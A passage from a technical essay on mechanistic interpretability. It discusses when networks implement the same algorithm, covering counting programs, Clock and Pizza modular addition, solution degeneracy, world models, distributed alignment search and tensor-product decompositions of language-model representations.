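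These copies should count as the same algorithm. A reasonable test is whether an invertible map turns each internal state of one model into the corresponding state of the other at every step. If so, the two models keep the same information and differ only by relabelling. The result depends on which maps one allows. If only rotations are allowed, the distances between states must also match. Allowing any invertible map makes many more models count as the same, because such a map can change those distances, for example by bending a circle into a tangle.

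### Three programs for counting

The counting task has at least three solutions that differ by more than relabelling. Besides the Up-Down program, Grant and colleagues describe an Up-Up program, which counts demonstration tokens and response tokens separately and stops when the two counts are equal. Their third program goes back over the whole sequence at every step instead of keeping a running count. It gives each demonstration token the value 1 and each response token the value −1, and predicts the end marker when the values sum to 0 and the trigger has appeared.

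After three demonstration tokens, the trigger and one response, the three programs look like this:

| Program | What it has stored | How it finds that two responses remain |
|---|---|---|
| Up-Down | count 2, phase response | reads the count |
| Up-Up | demonstration count 3, response count 1, phase response | 3 − 1 |
| Sum over the history | the tokens themselves | 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 |

The programs give the same predictions for sequences of any length, but they store different information. After five demonstrations and three responses, the Up-Down program is in the same state as in the table, while the Up-Up program stores 5 and 3 instead of 3 and 1. With up to 20 objects, the Up-Down program needs 42 states and the Up-Up program needs 251. No invertible map can match 42 states to 251, so the programs are different algorithms even if their states can be relabelled.

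Now suppose a network stores the two counts of the Up-Up program as a vector $s=(d,r)$, and leave the phase to a separate unit. A demonstration token adds $(1,0)$, a response token adds $(0,1)$, and the readout $w=(1,-1)$ gives the number of responses that remain, $w^\top s=d-r$. Take any invertible matrix $A$. A second network can store $v=As$ instead, add $A(1,0)^\top$ or $A(0,1)^\top$ at each step, and use the readout $w^\top A^{-1}$. Since

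$$w^\top A^{-1}v=w^\top A^{-1}A\,s=w^\top s ,$$

it behaves identically on every input.

For example, let the rows of $A$ be (1, −1) and (1, 1). The state (3, 1) becomes (2, 4), where 2 is the number of responses remaining and 4 is the number of tokens counted so far. The new readout is (1, 0), so the network's answer now depends only on the first unit. Someone who examined only that unit would conclude that the network runs the Up-Down program, but a linear map would still recover the two original counts. Grant and colleagues offer the same explanation for why one kind of linear map let them fit both programs to the same trained networks. The second unit distinguishes the programs here, because a network that really ran the Up-Down program would not keep the number of tokens counted.

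### What continuous weights add

Programs also have infinitely many equivalents. As Grant and colleagues note, the Up-Down program could add 1 to its count at every step and immediately subtract it again. A programmer can also rename variables or insert lines that do nothing. Both kinds of model have infinitely many solutions, so the number of solutions does not make one kind more expressive than the other.

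The difference is that solutions with continuous weights can form a connected range. Consider the matrices

$$A_t=\begin{pmatrix}1&-t\\t&1\end{pmatrix}$$

as $t$ moves from 0 to 1. At $t=0$ the network stores the two counts, and at $t=1$ it stores the remaining number and the total. The determinant is $1+t^2$, which is never zero, so every network along the way is an exact solution. At $t=0.5$ the state (3, 1) becomes (2.5, 2.5), and the readout (1.2, −0.4) still gives 2. Neither of those stored numbers is a variable in any of the three programs.

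Networks can also blend algorithms. If one group of units runs the Up-Down program and another runs the Up-Up program, the output can be $\lambda$ times the first answer plus $1-\lambda$ times the second, which is correct for every $\lambda$. Gradient descent, which trains a network by changing all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces its error, can stop at any of these mixtures because they all have zero error. The starting weights, the noise in training and any extra penalties determine which mixture it reaches.

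A program with real-valued variables could contain the same formula, with $\lambda$ as a named constant, so the range comes from continuous values and is not specific to neural networks. But a programmer would have to write that formula deliberately, and a reader could then see it. Ordinary edits change a discrete program in jumps, and most single-character edits break it.

The range also has gaps. Exchanging the two counts is a relabelling with determinant −1, so any continuous path of 2 × 2 matrices to it from $t=0$ must pass through determinant zero, where the network would give different pairs of counts the same state. A third unit removes the gap, because the state can then rotate through the extra dimension. Whether the solutions that training finds in large networks are connected is an empirical question and can't be determined from this example.

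Solutions that behave identically in theory may still differ in practice. If random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 disturbs each of the two counters, the readout (1, −1) has an error of about 0.14. Multiplying the stored state by 10 and dividing the readout by 10 reduces the error to 0.014, but requires ten times as much activity. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (2026) analyses such trade-offs in networks that must recall a stimulus. Keeping the weights small produces a simple solution in which the input, recurrent and output weights all line up with a single direction. Keeping activity low produces a solution that briefly amplifies the stimulus and spreads it over many patterns of activity. Standard training tends to produce the simple solution.

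### The Clock and the Pizza

The most disputed example of different solutions in trained networks is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 59. The networks they studied most closely represented each number as a point on a circle, and the paper describes two ways of adding such points.

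The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the angles. On a 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum is 390°, which is the same as 30°, or 1 o'clock. Adding angles requires the network to multiply the coordinates of the two points.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead. For 10 and 3, the midpoint lies at an angle of 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the rim. The midpoint of 0 and 1 also lies at 15°, and that of 6 and 7 lies at 195°, directly opposite. The midpoints of all pairs that add up to 1 lie on this line through the centre, and doubling their angles gives 30°. A network can double the angle approximately using only absolute values, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is within about 0.17 of $\cos 2t$, so the method suits networks whose units cannot easily multiply.

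If $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, $c$ is a candidate answer and $w$ is a multiple of $2\pi/59$, the networks score the candidate by

$$Q_{\text{Clock}}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}}=\big|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

Both scores are highest for the correct $c$, but the Pizza's score shrinks when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite. On the 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, so the algorithm cannot distinguish a sum of 2 from a sum of 8. With 59 numbers no pair is exactly opposite, but the worst pairs get less than 3% of the full score. Networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently.

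Zhong and colleagues compared a standard transformer with one that had constant attention, which combined the two inputs in fixed proportions. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. That network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. The standard transformer got every sum right with three circles, and its scores for the correct answers hardly depended on the distance between the inputs.

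They then trained many networks with attention set between these two extremes. As attention became stronger, the measurements switched from Pizza-like to Clock-like, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks had measurements between the two, possibly because some of their circles worked as Clocks and others as Pizzas. These networks are the closest the experiment comes to showing the blended solutions that the counting example allows.

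Later researchers doubted that the Clock and the Pizza were two different algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argued that the networks share one abstract algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, trained hundreds of networks and also downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. They grouped first-layer neurons by the circle they responded to and examined the neurons' inputs. In both downloaded networks, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variance in a group's inputs, and the inputs filled a disc in those dimensions, so even the Clock network had the geometry that the Pizza algorithm predicts.

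Networks that received the two numbers side by side, rather than summed, formed a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) and needed four dimensions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues proved that both the disc and the torus follow if each neuron adds one wave in $a$ to one wave in $b$. The shape is a disc if the two waves always have the same phase, and a torus if their phases are independent. Since the disc is a linear projection of the torus, they treat the two as one family and conclude that similar networks may learn similar circuits after all.

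This conclusion depends on which maps count as relabelling. A torus encodes both numbers and their order, a disc generally encodes the two numbers without their order, and a circle of sums encodes only the answer. Projecting a torus onto a disc discards information, just as going from two counters to one does, so a strict test would still treat the torus and the disc as different. Modular addition does seem to have more than one solution, although the Clock and the Pizza are probably not two algorithms that transformers commonly learn. Zhong and colleagues found that only 34% of their one-layer transformers with perfect validation accuracy met their criterion for circular representations. For networks with two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. The other representations included lines and three-dimensional curves, which they left largely unexplained.

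### Orderly and fractured networks

Two solutions can also differ in how well they are organized. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, and plotting a hidden unit's activation at every pixel shows what that unit contributes.

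One such network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a project in which people bred images over many generations by selecting the ones they liked. The researchers converted it to an ordinary layered network without changing its computation. They then trained networks by stochastic gradient descent to draw the same skull. These networks produced the same picture with hidden units very different from those of the Picbreeder network.

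Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' internals a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means the network computes one concept in several disconnected places, and "entangled" means parts that should be independent affect each other. Their ideal is a unified factored representation, which computes each concept once and keeps separate concepts apart. The evolved networks came close to this. Varying a single weight in them was much better at changing one meaningful feature of the picture while preserving the rest than it was in the trained networks.

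Relabelling cannot explain this difference, because reordering the units would not change the effect of varying a weight. But symbolic models can be fractured too, and Kumar and colleagues compare fracture to spaghetti code. A counting program could have a separate rule for each number of objects from 1 to 20. It would match the Up-Down program on every trained quantity and fail at 21. Such duplication is easier to find in a program, because a reader would notice the twenty rules, whereas finding it in a network takes an investigation.

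The experiment does not identify the cause of the fracture, because the evolved and trained networks differed in more than the learning algorithm. The evolved networks grew gradually from smaller ones, and the search did not start with a skull as its target. Kumar and colleagues say that other uses of gradient descent might avoid the fracture and that evolution towards a fixed target might also cause it.

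### How much trained networks vary

When a task has many solutions, training often finds different ones on different runs. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reported that recurrent networks with identical training settings reached qualitatively different solutions, but only a handful of types. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found several internal structures for one task and one training objective, with some features preserved across most runs. Comparing many runs was the only way to tell the shared features from accidents of a single run.

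Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) ran the largest systematic test, reported in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. Solution degeneracy is their term for differences between networks that perform a task equally well. They trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks, usually in groups of 50 that differed only in their random starting weights. The tasks were remembering the last signal on each of several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing sine waves, and tracking a position from speed and direction. They stopped training each network once its error fell to a set threshold, so that all networks in a comparison performed about equally well.

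They measured variation at three levels. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trials or the delay and recorded how widely the networks' errors spread. For dynamics, they lined up each pair of networks using the best rotation or reflection, then compared how the internal states change over time. For weights, they found the best reordering of the units, then compared the weight matrices.

Harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more similar but their weights more different. Adding channels had this effect in all four tasks, and lengthening the delay had it in the pulse task. Networks in the pulse task also became more similar internally when they had to report the size of the difference between the pulses as well as its sign. This may be because extra outputs rule out some solutions. If a network in the counting task also had to report how many objects it had seen, it could no longer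 rely on the Up-Down count alone, which would eliminate one of the three programs. Larger networks and structural penalties on the weights reduced variation at all three levels.

These distances probably include some relabelling, so their trends are more informative than their absolute sizes. Because the units apply tanh, reversing the sign of a unit and all its connections doesn't change the network's function, but the weight measure corrects only for the order of units. The dynamics measure corrects for rotations but not stretching, so it can give a nonzero distance between two counting networks related by a matrix $A$ that stretches the state.

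Huang and colleagues suggest that harder tasks have more isolated solutions, separated by steeper barriers, and they cite research on feedforward networks that is consistent with this. If they are right, the solutions to a hard task may form many separate patches, each of them continuous.

### Accurate predictions from an incoherent map

The solution sets so far assume that the models agree on the chosen inputs. Nobody can test a large world model on every input, and near-agreement on the tested ones can hide serious errors. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, whose true map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The models predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. But the map the researchers reconstructed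 from these predictions contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist.

Checking whether a model's individual moves are legal can reveal almost nothing about whether it tracks the state of a game. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A move is illegal only if the column is already full, so a model that always picks a column at random, without tracking the board, still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

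Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. Two journeys that reach the same intersection with the same destination should allow the same continuations, and the compression test checks whether the model treats them alike. For two journeys in different states, the distinction test finds the shortest continuations that are legal in one state but not in the other. It then measures what share of these differences the model captures (recall) and what share of the differences the model draws are real (precision). The random column-picker has a recall of zero.

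The models' route planning broke down when the researchers introduced detours, because their maps were faulty. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model whose next-token predictions are exactly right after every legal sequence has recovered the map, in the sense that it allows all and only the legal routes. Their transformers were right on almost all ordinary journeys but wrong elsewhere, so their behaviour differed from that of a model with the correct map. Passing the tests would not show which algorithm a model uses, because the Up-Down and Up-Up programs would both pass perfectly.

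A different training objective can reduce the fault. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) trained models on the shortest-path version of the same benchmark. Predicting several future tokens at once improved their precision on the compression test, so part of the problem came from training models to predict only one turn at a time.

### When hidden differences become visible

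New inputs, such as detours or longer trials, can distinguish algorithms only if their outputs differ on some input. The three counting programs always produce the same output, so telling them apart requires changing something inside the model. An interchange intervention replaces part of a model's internal state with the same part from another run. Suppose one run has produced one response after three demonstrations, and a second run has just finished five demonstrations and the trigger. Copying the count from the second run into the first makes the Up-Down program produce five more responses. Copying the demonstration count makes the Up-Up program produce four more, because it has already produced one. The third program still produces two more, because it stores no count and adds up the tokens in its own run again.

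Intervening on the inputs would not have distinguished the internal solutions. Thomas (2025) argues more generally in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* that different internal mechanisms can give the same results under every intervention on observable variables. He argues that ordinary training does not determine which of these mechanisms a model learns, and so permits fractured representations. His argument is theoretical, and he leaves experiments to later work.

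Further training can also distinguish models that behave alike. If a final question about how many objects there had been were added to the counting task, a network with two counters would only need to learn a new readout, but a network with the Up-Down count would have to change how it counts, because its count is zero at the end of every trial.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces for our own solar system, but it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger version of the experiment with 10,000 solar systems, they searched for a formula that matched the predicted strength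 of the force. Newton's law makes the force proportional to the product of the masses divided by the squared distance. The search found a different wrong law for each of five samples, including one in which the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of one mass. The search recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

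The comparison across solar systems is somewhat unfair because the comparison model received each planet's mass, while the transformer received only positions. The force on a planet is its mass times its acceleration, and its orbit reveals its acceleration but almost nothing about its mass. The missing masses could account for some of the strange formulas, but they do not obviously explain the poor predictions within our own solar system, where each planet's mass is fixed.

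Board games and simple grids avoid this difficulty because the sequence of moves determines the state. In one task, a marker moves left and right along a line with five positions. Every model's top prediction was always a legal move. The researchers then assigned each position a random label, trained the models further on a few examples, and checked whether they gave the same label to sequences ending in the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, an LSTM scored 0.78 and a transformer 0.48.

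In the board game Othello, a model trained further to reconstruct the board often produced a wrong board that still had exactly the right set of legal moves. Models also tended to group different boards that had the same legal moves. Both results would be expected if training on next moves rewarded only the distinctions that next moves require. However, a poor result after further training does not prove that the information was missing, because it may have been present in a form that the extra training failed to use.

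### From small networks to large ones

Most of this evidence comes from networks that are tiny by current standards, each trained on one narrow task. Zhong and colleagues caution that they studied a single problem, and Kumar and colleagues offer their picture-drawing networks as an analogy for large models but do not claim to have shown fracture in those models. Large language models, by contrast, learn from data that require many kinds of answer about the same facts. Huang and colleagues found that requiring an additional output made networks' dynamics more alike, so broad training may rule out some of the shortcuts that worked for taxi routes or Othello moves.

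The effect of size is harder to predict. Larger recurrent networks varied less in the same experiments, which suggests that results from small networks may overstate how much large ones vary. But the weights differed more when the tasks were harder, and large models are trained on much harder tasks. This is difficult to test directly because comparing 50 independent runs takes little compute for a network with 128 units but a prohibitive amount for a leading language model.

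## Symbolic variables inside trained networks

An analyst has to find the count before copying it from one run into another. A program keeps the count in a named variable, but a trained network may encode it across all 128 of its units, which also encode the phase. Methods for finding such variables can show that a continuous network works much like a short program. They can also make a network appear to work that way when it doesn't, because the analyst chooses both the program and how to read the network.

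### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns where a network encodes a variable. The analyst begins by choosing a program that might describe the network, such as the Up-Down program, which has a single count that goes up and then down. DAS assumes that some rotation $Q$ of the hidden state $h$ sorts it into blocks, one for each variable and one for everything else:

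$$Qh=\begin{pmatrix}z_{\text{count}}\\ z_{\text{phase}}\\ z_{\text{extra}}\end{pmatrix}.$$

To swap the count, the analyst takes a hidden state from a target run and another from a source run and rotates both. The source's count block then replaces the target's, and the inverse rotation turns the result back into an ordinary hidden state:

$$h_{\text{new}}=Q^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,Q\,h_{\text{target}}+D\,Q\,h_{\text{source}}\big],$$

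where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with ones for the dimensions of the count block and zeros elsewhere. The network then carries on from $h_{\text{new}}$.

The two-unit counter from the first section shows the arithmetic. Its rotation has the rows (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), so the first rotated number is 0.05 times the count, and the second is 0 before the trigger and 0.5 after it. Suppose the target run has processed three demonstration tokens, the trigger and one response. Its state is (−0.22, 0.46), which rotates to (0.10, 0.5). The source run has processed seven demonstration tokens and no trigger, so its state is (0.28, 0.21), which rotates to (0.35, 0). Replacing the target's 0.10 with the source's 0.35 gives (0.35, 0.5), which rotates back to (−0.02, 0.61). The network should now produce seven more responses, since it has the source's count and the target's phase.

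Copying a single unit would fail. For example, copying only the first unit from the source would give the state (0.28, 0.46), which rotates to (0.5, 0.2). This represents a count of ten and a phase between demonstration and response. Grant and colleagues saw this problem in a trained LSTM with 20 units. Two of its units tracked the count closely, but copying both had the intended effect in only 39.9% of swaps.

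In a trained network, $Q$ is unknown, so DAS learns it using the program's behavior as the target. The analyst runs the program on both sequences, swaps its count variable and records the program's subsequent outputs. Gradient descent then adjusts $Q$, with the network's weights fixed, to make the network's outputs after a swap match the program's as often as possible. Grant and colleagues trained each rotation on 10,000 swaps and tested it on new ones. In each run, they chose the swap point at random from the demonstration and response tokens.

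The score, called interchange intervention accuracy (interchange accuracy for short), is the share of test swaps after which the network behaves exactly as the program would. This is a strict standard in the counting task, because one wrong response token or a misplaced end marker fails the whole trial.

The analyst also has to choose the size of each block. Grant and colleagues tried blocks of 16 dimensions and blocks of half the hidden state, and kept whichever worked better. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes Boundless DAS, a version that learns the block boundaries together with the rotation.

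Part of a network's state can match a symbolic variable perfectly and still have a different underlying structure. In the original DAS experiments, one network judged lexical entailment, such as whether every puppy is a dog. DAS found a part of its state that perfectly fitted a yes-or-no entailment variable, but this part could be split into smaller parts that encoded which words were present. The swaps had therefore moved information about the words between runs, and the entailment judgement changed as a result. A similar variable for whether two objects were equal did not split in this way.

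### What the counting networks learned

Grant and colleagues applied DAS to two kinds of recurrent network (GRUs and LSTMs) and to small transformers. They usually trained five copies for each condition and analysed them only once the networks got over 99% of trials right, including trials with the four quantities held out of training. Transformers without position information never reached 99% on the Same-Object version, which uses the same token for both demonstrations and responses.

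For the recurrent networks, the table gives interchange accuracy for the count in the Up-Down program and the demonstration count in the Up-Up program, which counts demonstrations and responses separately.

| Network and task | Map | Up-Down count | Up-Up demonstration count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, Multi-Object | rotation | 95% | 48% |
| GRU, Multi-Object | general linear | 99% | 92% |
| LSTM, Multi-Object | rotation | 99% | 54% |
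| LSTM, Multi-Object | general linear | 99% | 98% |
| GRU, Same-Object | rotation | 37% | 25% |
| GRU, Same-Object | general linear | 99% | 97% |
| LSTM, Same-Object | rotation | 96% | 86% |
| LSTM, Same-Object | general linear | 99% | 98% |

On the Multi-Object task, rotations clearly favour the Up-Down program, and a plot of one GRU's hidden states supports this reading. The state moves along a line as demonstration tokens arrive, jumps sideways at the trigger, and returns along a parallel line during the responses, as it does in the invented two-unit counter. Training on next-token prediction alone produced something close to a count variable in this network.

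The Same-Object GRUs are harder to interpret. In the one that Grant and colleagues plotted, the trigger sends the state back to the start of a parallel line, and the responses then move it forwards. The size of each step depends on how many objects there were. The total distance appears to be fixed, with a few large steps after a small number of objects and many small steps after a large number.

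The researchers wrote a fourth program to match this pattern, with a bar 20 units long. After four objects, for example, each response advances the bar by 5 units. Under a rotation, the program reached an interchange accuracy of only 58.1% on the GRU from the plot. So none of the programs they tried describes this network well in terms of orthogonal variables.

Replacing the rotation with a general invertible linear map (plus a constant shift) changes the result. A rotation preserves angles, so the directions for count and phase must be perpendicular in the network itself, a constraint that a general linear map removes. With the general map, the Same-Object GRUs scored over 95% on the variables of both the Up-Down and the Up-Up program. The two results are compatible, as the earlier example with two counters showed.

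Linear maps fit some programs better than others. The progress-bar program reached 72.2% on a Multi-Object GRU and 89.4% on the Same-Object one. I would not rule the program out on this evidence, because 89.4% is close to the other scores, especially as the evidence comes from one network of each kind and the plot had suggested the program. Grant and colleagues are similarly careful about the scores above 95%. They conclude that a count can be recovered from the Same-Object GRUs and used to control them, but not that these networks have a distinct count variable as the Multi-Object networks do.

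When the count is limited to one dimension, the difference between the tasks shows up even with linear maps. Interchange accuracy for the Up-Down count was still 94% in the Multi-Object GRUs, so a single number captures most of what their count does. It fell to 68% in the Same-Object GRUs.

A network can also score high while departing from the program. In the LSTM with 20 units, the count goes up one extra step at the trigger, as if another object had appeared, and then down two steps at the first response. The Up-Down program does neither, but the interchange accuracy could not reflect this because none of the swaps took place at a trigger.

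GRUs with larger hidden states generally aligned better with the Up-Down program, perhaps because extra dimensions make it easier to keep its variables at right angles. During training, interchange accuracy rose at about the same time as task accuracy. This suggests that the networks did not first memorize separate solutions for different quantities and merge them later, because alignment should then have lagged behind task accuracy.

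### Graded variables

In the Multi-Object GRUs, swaps failed gradually more often as the counts became larger and as the difference between the source and target counts grew. Grant and colleagues call variables that behave this way graded.

A graded variable is a part of the hidden state that can be swapped like a program variable, but with a success rate that varies smoothly with the values. If the variable were discrete but unreliable, its failures would not depend on the size of the numbers. The failures also do not reflect ordinary inaccuracy on the task, since the same networks counted correctly in over 99% of trials without intervention. A graded variable may therefore cause problems only when someone edits it.

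Part of the effect could come from the map that DAS learns. Suppose the learned rotation in the two-unit counter is 10 degrees off. A swap then moves the count by only 97% of the intended distance. Changing a count of 2 to 5 gives 4.91, which still rounds to 5, but changing 1 to 19 gives 18.46, which rounds to 18. Swaps between counts 17 or more apart would all fail, even though the counter works perfectly.

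Even with a faulty rotation, failures that increase with the distance between counts suggest that the network arranges its counts along something like a number line. If each count had its own direction, at right angles to all the others, any two counts would be equally far apart, and a slightly wrong rotation would harm all swaps about equally. Distance doesn't affect swaps of an integer variable in a program either, since overwriting 1 with 19 is as reliable as overwriting 1 with 2.

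Practice may be a simpler explanation for the higher failure rate at large counts. A network passes through the small counts on its way to a large one, so it gets more practice with small counts. The swaps used to train the rotation also involved small counts more often. Grant and colleagues mention both explanations but did not test either. They also compare the results with the size and distance effects in human number judgements, but the resemblance is loose. People find numbers harder to compare when they are close together, whereas these swaps failed more often when the numbers were far apart.

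### Transformers that count again at every step

The transformers solved the same task without keeping a running count. Grant and colleagues tested this in two-layer networks by replacing the entire output of the first layer at one response token with the corresponding output from another run. The transformers still finished their original sequence correctly in 96.4% of trials, whereas a network that carried its count forward in that output would have continued from the other run's count. A search for a running count using DAS reached only 11% to 13% interchange accuracy.

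These transformers come closer to the third counting program, which goes back over the tokens and adds them up at every step. Attention suits this method because it takes a weighted average of vectors from the earlier tokens. Suppose each demonstration token supplies 1, each response token supplies −1, and all the weights are equal. After three demonstrations and one response, the average is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. The average reaches zero exactly when the network should produce the end marker.

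Grant and colleagues tested this account in a one-layer transformer without position information, trained on a simplified version of the task. Adding the contribution of one extra response token to the attention calculation should change the average in the example to (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2, so the sequence should end one response early. When they added contributions this way, the end marker moved as predicted every time.

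Transformers that receive position information can also take a shortcut and infer the number of objects from the trigger's position. In the Multi-Object task, swapping the value that a single token contributes had the predicted effect in 80.0% of trials. Inserting meaningless tokens among the demonstrations made position a poor guide to quantity and raised the figure to 93.5%.

They also proved that a transformer needs at least $t$ layers to carry a running state through $t$ steps. The proof assumes the network can compute each state only from the one immediately before it, so each layer adds one step. The pairwise method for updating beliefs described earlier doesn't have this restriction, and would need about six rounds instead of 41 for the longest counting sequence. Two layers are too few for either method but enough for a simple sum. A language model can also write intermediate results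 as tokens and read them back, which gives it a running state outside its layers.

This difference determines what an edit to a world model has to change. Someone can set the count in a recurrent network by changing one hidden state. In a transformer that recounts, the same edit has no lasting effect unless it also changes what the earlier tokens contribute.

### Replacing a network's encodings with an equation

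DAS looks for a few variables and leaves the rest of the hidden state unexplained. McCoy and colleagues instead try to account for everything in an encoding that affects the output. Their method, DISCOVER, approximates each vector with a tensor product representation, the code that binds each object to its place by multiplying vectors. The equation is

$$E\approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b ,$$

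where the $f_i$ are vectors for the items (fillers), the $r_i$ are vectors for their positions (roles), and $W$ and $b$ stretch, rotate and shift the result to fit the network's own vector space.

The analyst chooses the fillers and roles, and training finds the numbers. For example, McCoy and colleagues trained ten GRUs to reverse lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. In each network, an encoder compresses the list into one vector and a decoder produces the reversed list from it. The researchers fitted the equation to the encoder's vectors, then gave the decoder the equation's vectors in place of the encoder's. When each role combined a letter's position from the left with its position from the right, the decoder still reversed at least 99.98% of the lists perfectly in all ten networks.

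The fit depends strongly on the choice of roles. For reversal, counting positions from the right worked almost as well as the two-sided scheme, but counting from the left worked poorly. Giving all letters the same role failed, as expected, because order matters in reversal. It worked well in networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter. A scheme that identified each position by its neighbouring letters did worse than the two-sided scheme despite having 729 roles rather than 21, so the method's success does not come simply from having many adjustable numbers.

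McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models, including Llama-3.1-8b and GPT-OSS-20b. They fitted the equation to the vector for the full stop after a list or sentence, because that position can collect information about everything before it. To see what the vector contained, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the preceding words from it. For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the decoder was always right, whether it received the model's vectors or the equation's.

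For more complex sentences, the decoder often did better with the equation's approximations than with the model's own vectors. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, it reconstructed 71% of sentences from the model's vectors and 96% from the approximations, although it had trained only on the model's vectors. McCoy and colleagues take this as evidence that the model implements a symbolic structure imperfectly and that the equation produces a cleaner copy. However, the information that the equation removes may have served purposes other than reconstructing the words, which this decoder could not reveal.

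A separate decoder also cannot show that the language model itself uses the structure. McCoy and colleagues tested this only in GPT-OSS, in experiments that took over 3,000 GPU hours. The six tasks covered arithmetic, logical syllogisms, short Python programs, and three kinds of sentence transformation. At all 25 layers, they replaced the vectors for the changing part of the input with vectors computed from the equation, and GPT-OSS then had to produce the answer. With roles designed for each task, GPT-OSS stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal accuracy. The best results came from assuming that each token's vector contained that token and all the earlier ones, each with its own role.

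The equation does not explain how GPT-OSS reaches its answers. For 7 + −6 × 3, the equation sums one term per token, and no term represents the product of −6 and 3. The multiplication must therefore happen in parts of the network that the equation does not replace. The analogous result in a world model would be a readable description of the state but not of the transition function.

### Editing symbols inside a language model

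Because the equation is a sum, an edit consists of subtracting one term and adding another. To change "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted the term for "polite" as the object's adjective and added the term for "polite" as the subject's. GPT-OSS then usually behaved as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving adjectives worked in 98.0% of cases, and moving prepositional phrases worked in 89.2%. In the Python task, changing which function the program called worked in 95% of cases. The average success rate across 31 types of edit was 90.3%.

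When the researchers replaced one word with another, editing only that word's own vector worked almost as well as also editing the traces the word had left in later tokens. Accuracy dropped substantially for changes of position unless they edited those traces too. Similarly, in the counting transformers, editing a single position was not enough to change what the network did next.

An equation could in principle fit by assigning an unrelated vector to each combination, such as one for "polite as the subject's adjective" and another for "polite as the object's adjective". This would be the coincidence that Fodor and Pylyshyn described. McCoy and colleagues tested for it by withholding some combinations while fitting the equation. In the letter tasks, for instance, they fitted the equation to lists that never had C in third place, then tested it on lists that contained such combinations.

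If the network had no systematic way to combine letters and positions, the best strategy would be to place the known letters correctly and guess the order of the rest. With three unseen combinations, that guess would be right one time in six. The equation was right much more often for nearly all the networks, which suggests that the networks build combinations from reusable parts. The exceptions were the standard transformer on a task that interleaved letters from both ends of a list, and GPT-OSS on arithmetic.

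This tests a network's representations, not its behaviour. Other researchers have repeatedly found that networks handle familiar words badly in positions where those words never appeared during training. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might build systematic codes only for the combinations in its training data, which would explain both the test's result and these failures.

The main limit on their conclusions is the choice of tasks. A short symbolic program could solve every task perfectly, and the researchers knew enough about each one to specify suitable roles by hand. They acknowledge that most natural language tasks are only partly systematic, and that neural networks outperform every known symbolic algorithm on many of these. The disputed claim is that continuous models have an advantage because they can use graded solutions that no short program matches. Such solutions are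 least likely to appear in tasks that a short program solves perfectly, so these results leave the claim largely open.

### Many explanations for one network

Finding one program that fits a network does not rule out others. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests identify only one explanation, a property they call identifiability. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list all its circuits, meaning the subnetworks that connect inputs to output.

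Of these circuits, 85 computed XOR perfectly on their own. The researchers then tried to interpret each unit as a logic gate by dividing its activations into those that count as 0 and those that count as 1. For example, a unit that adds the two inputs has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible input pairs. It is an OR gate if the boundary is between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if the boundary is between 1 and 2. On average, a circuit had about 536 complete interpretations that were consistent with all its activations.

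They also worked in the opposite direction, as DAS does, first choosing programs and then looking for their variables in the network. They tried only two programs for XOR. Both reached an interchange accuracy of 100%, and their variables could be matched to the network's units in 159 different ways.

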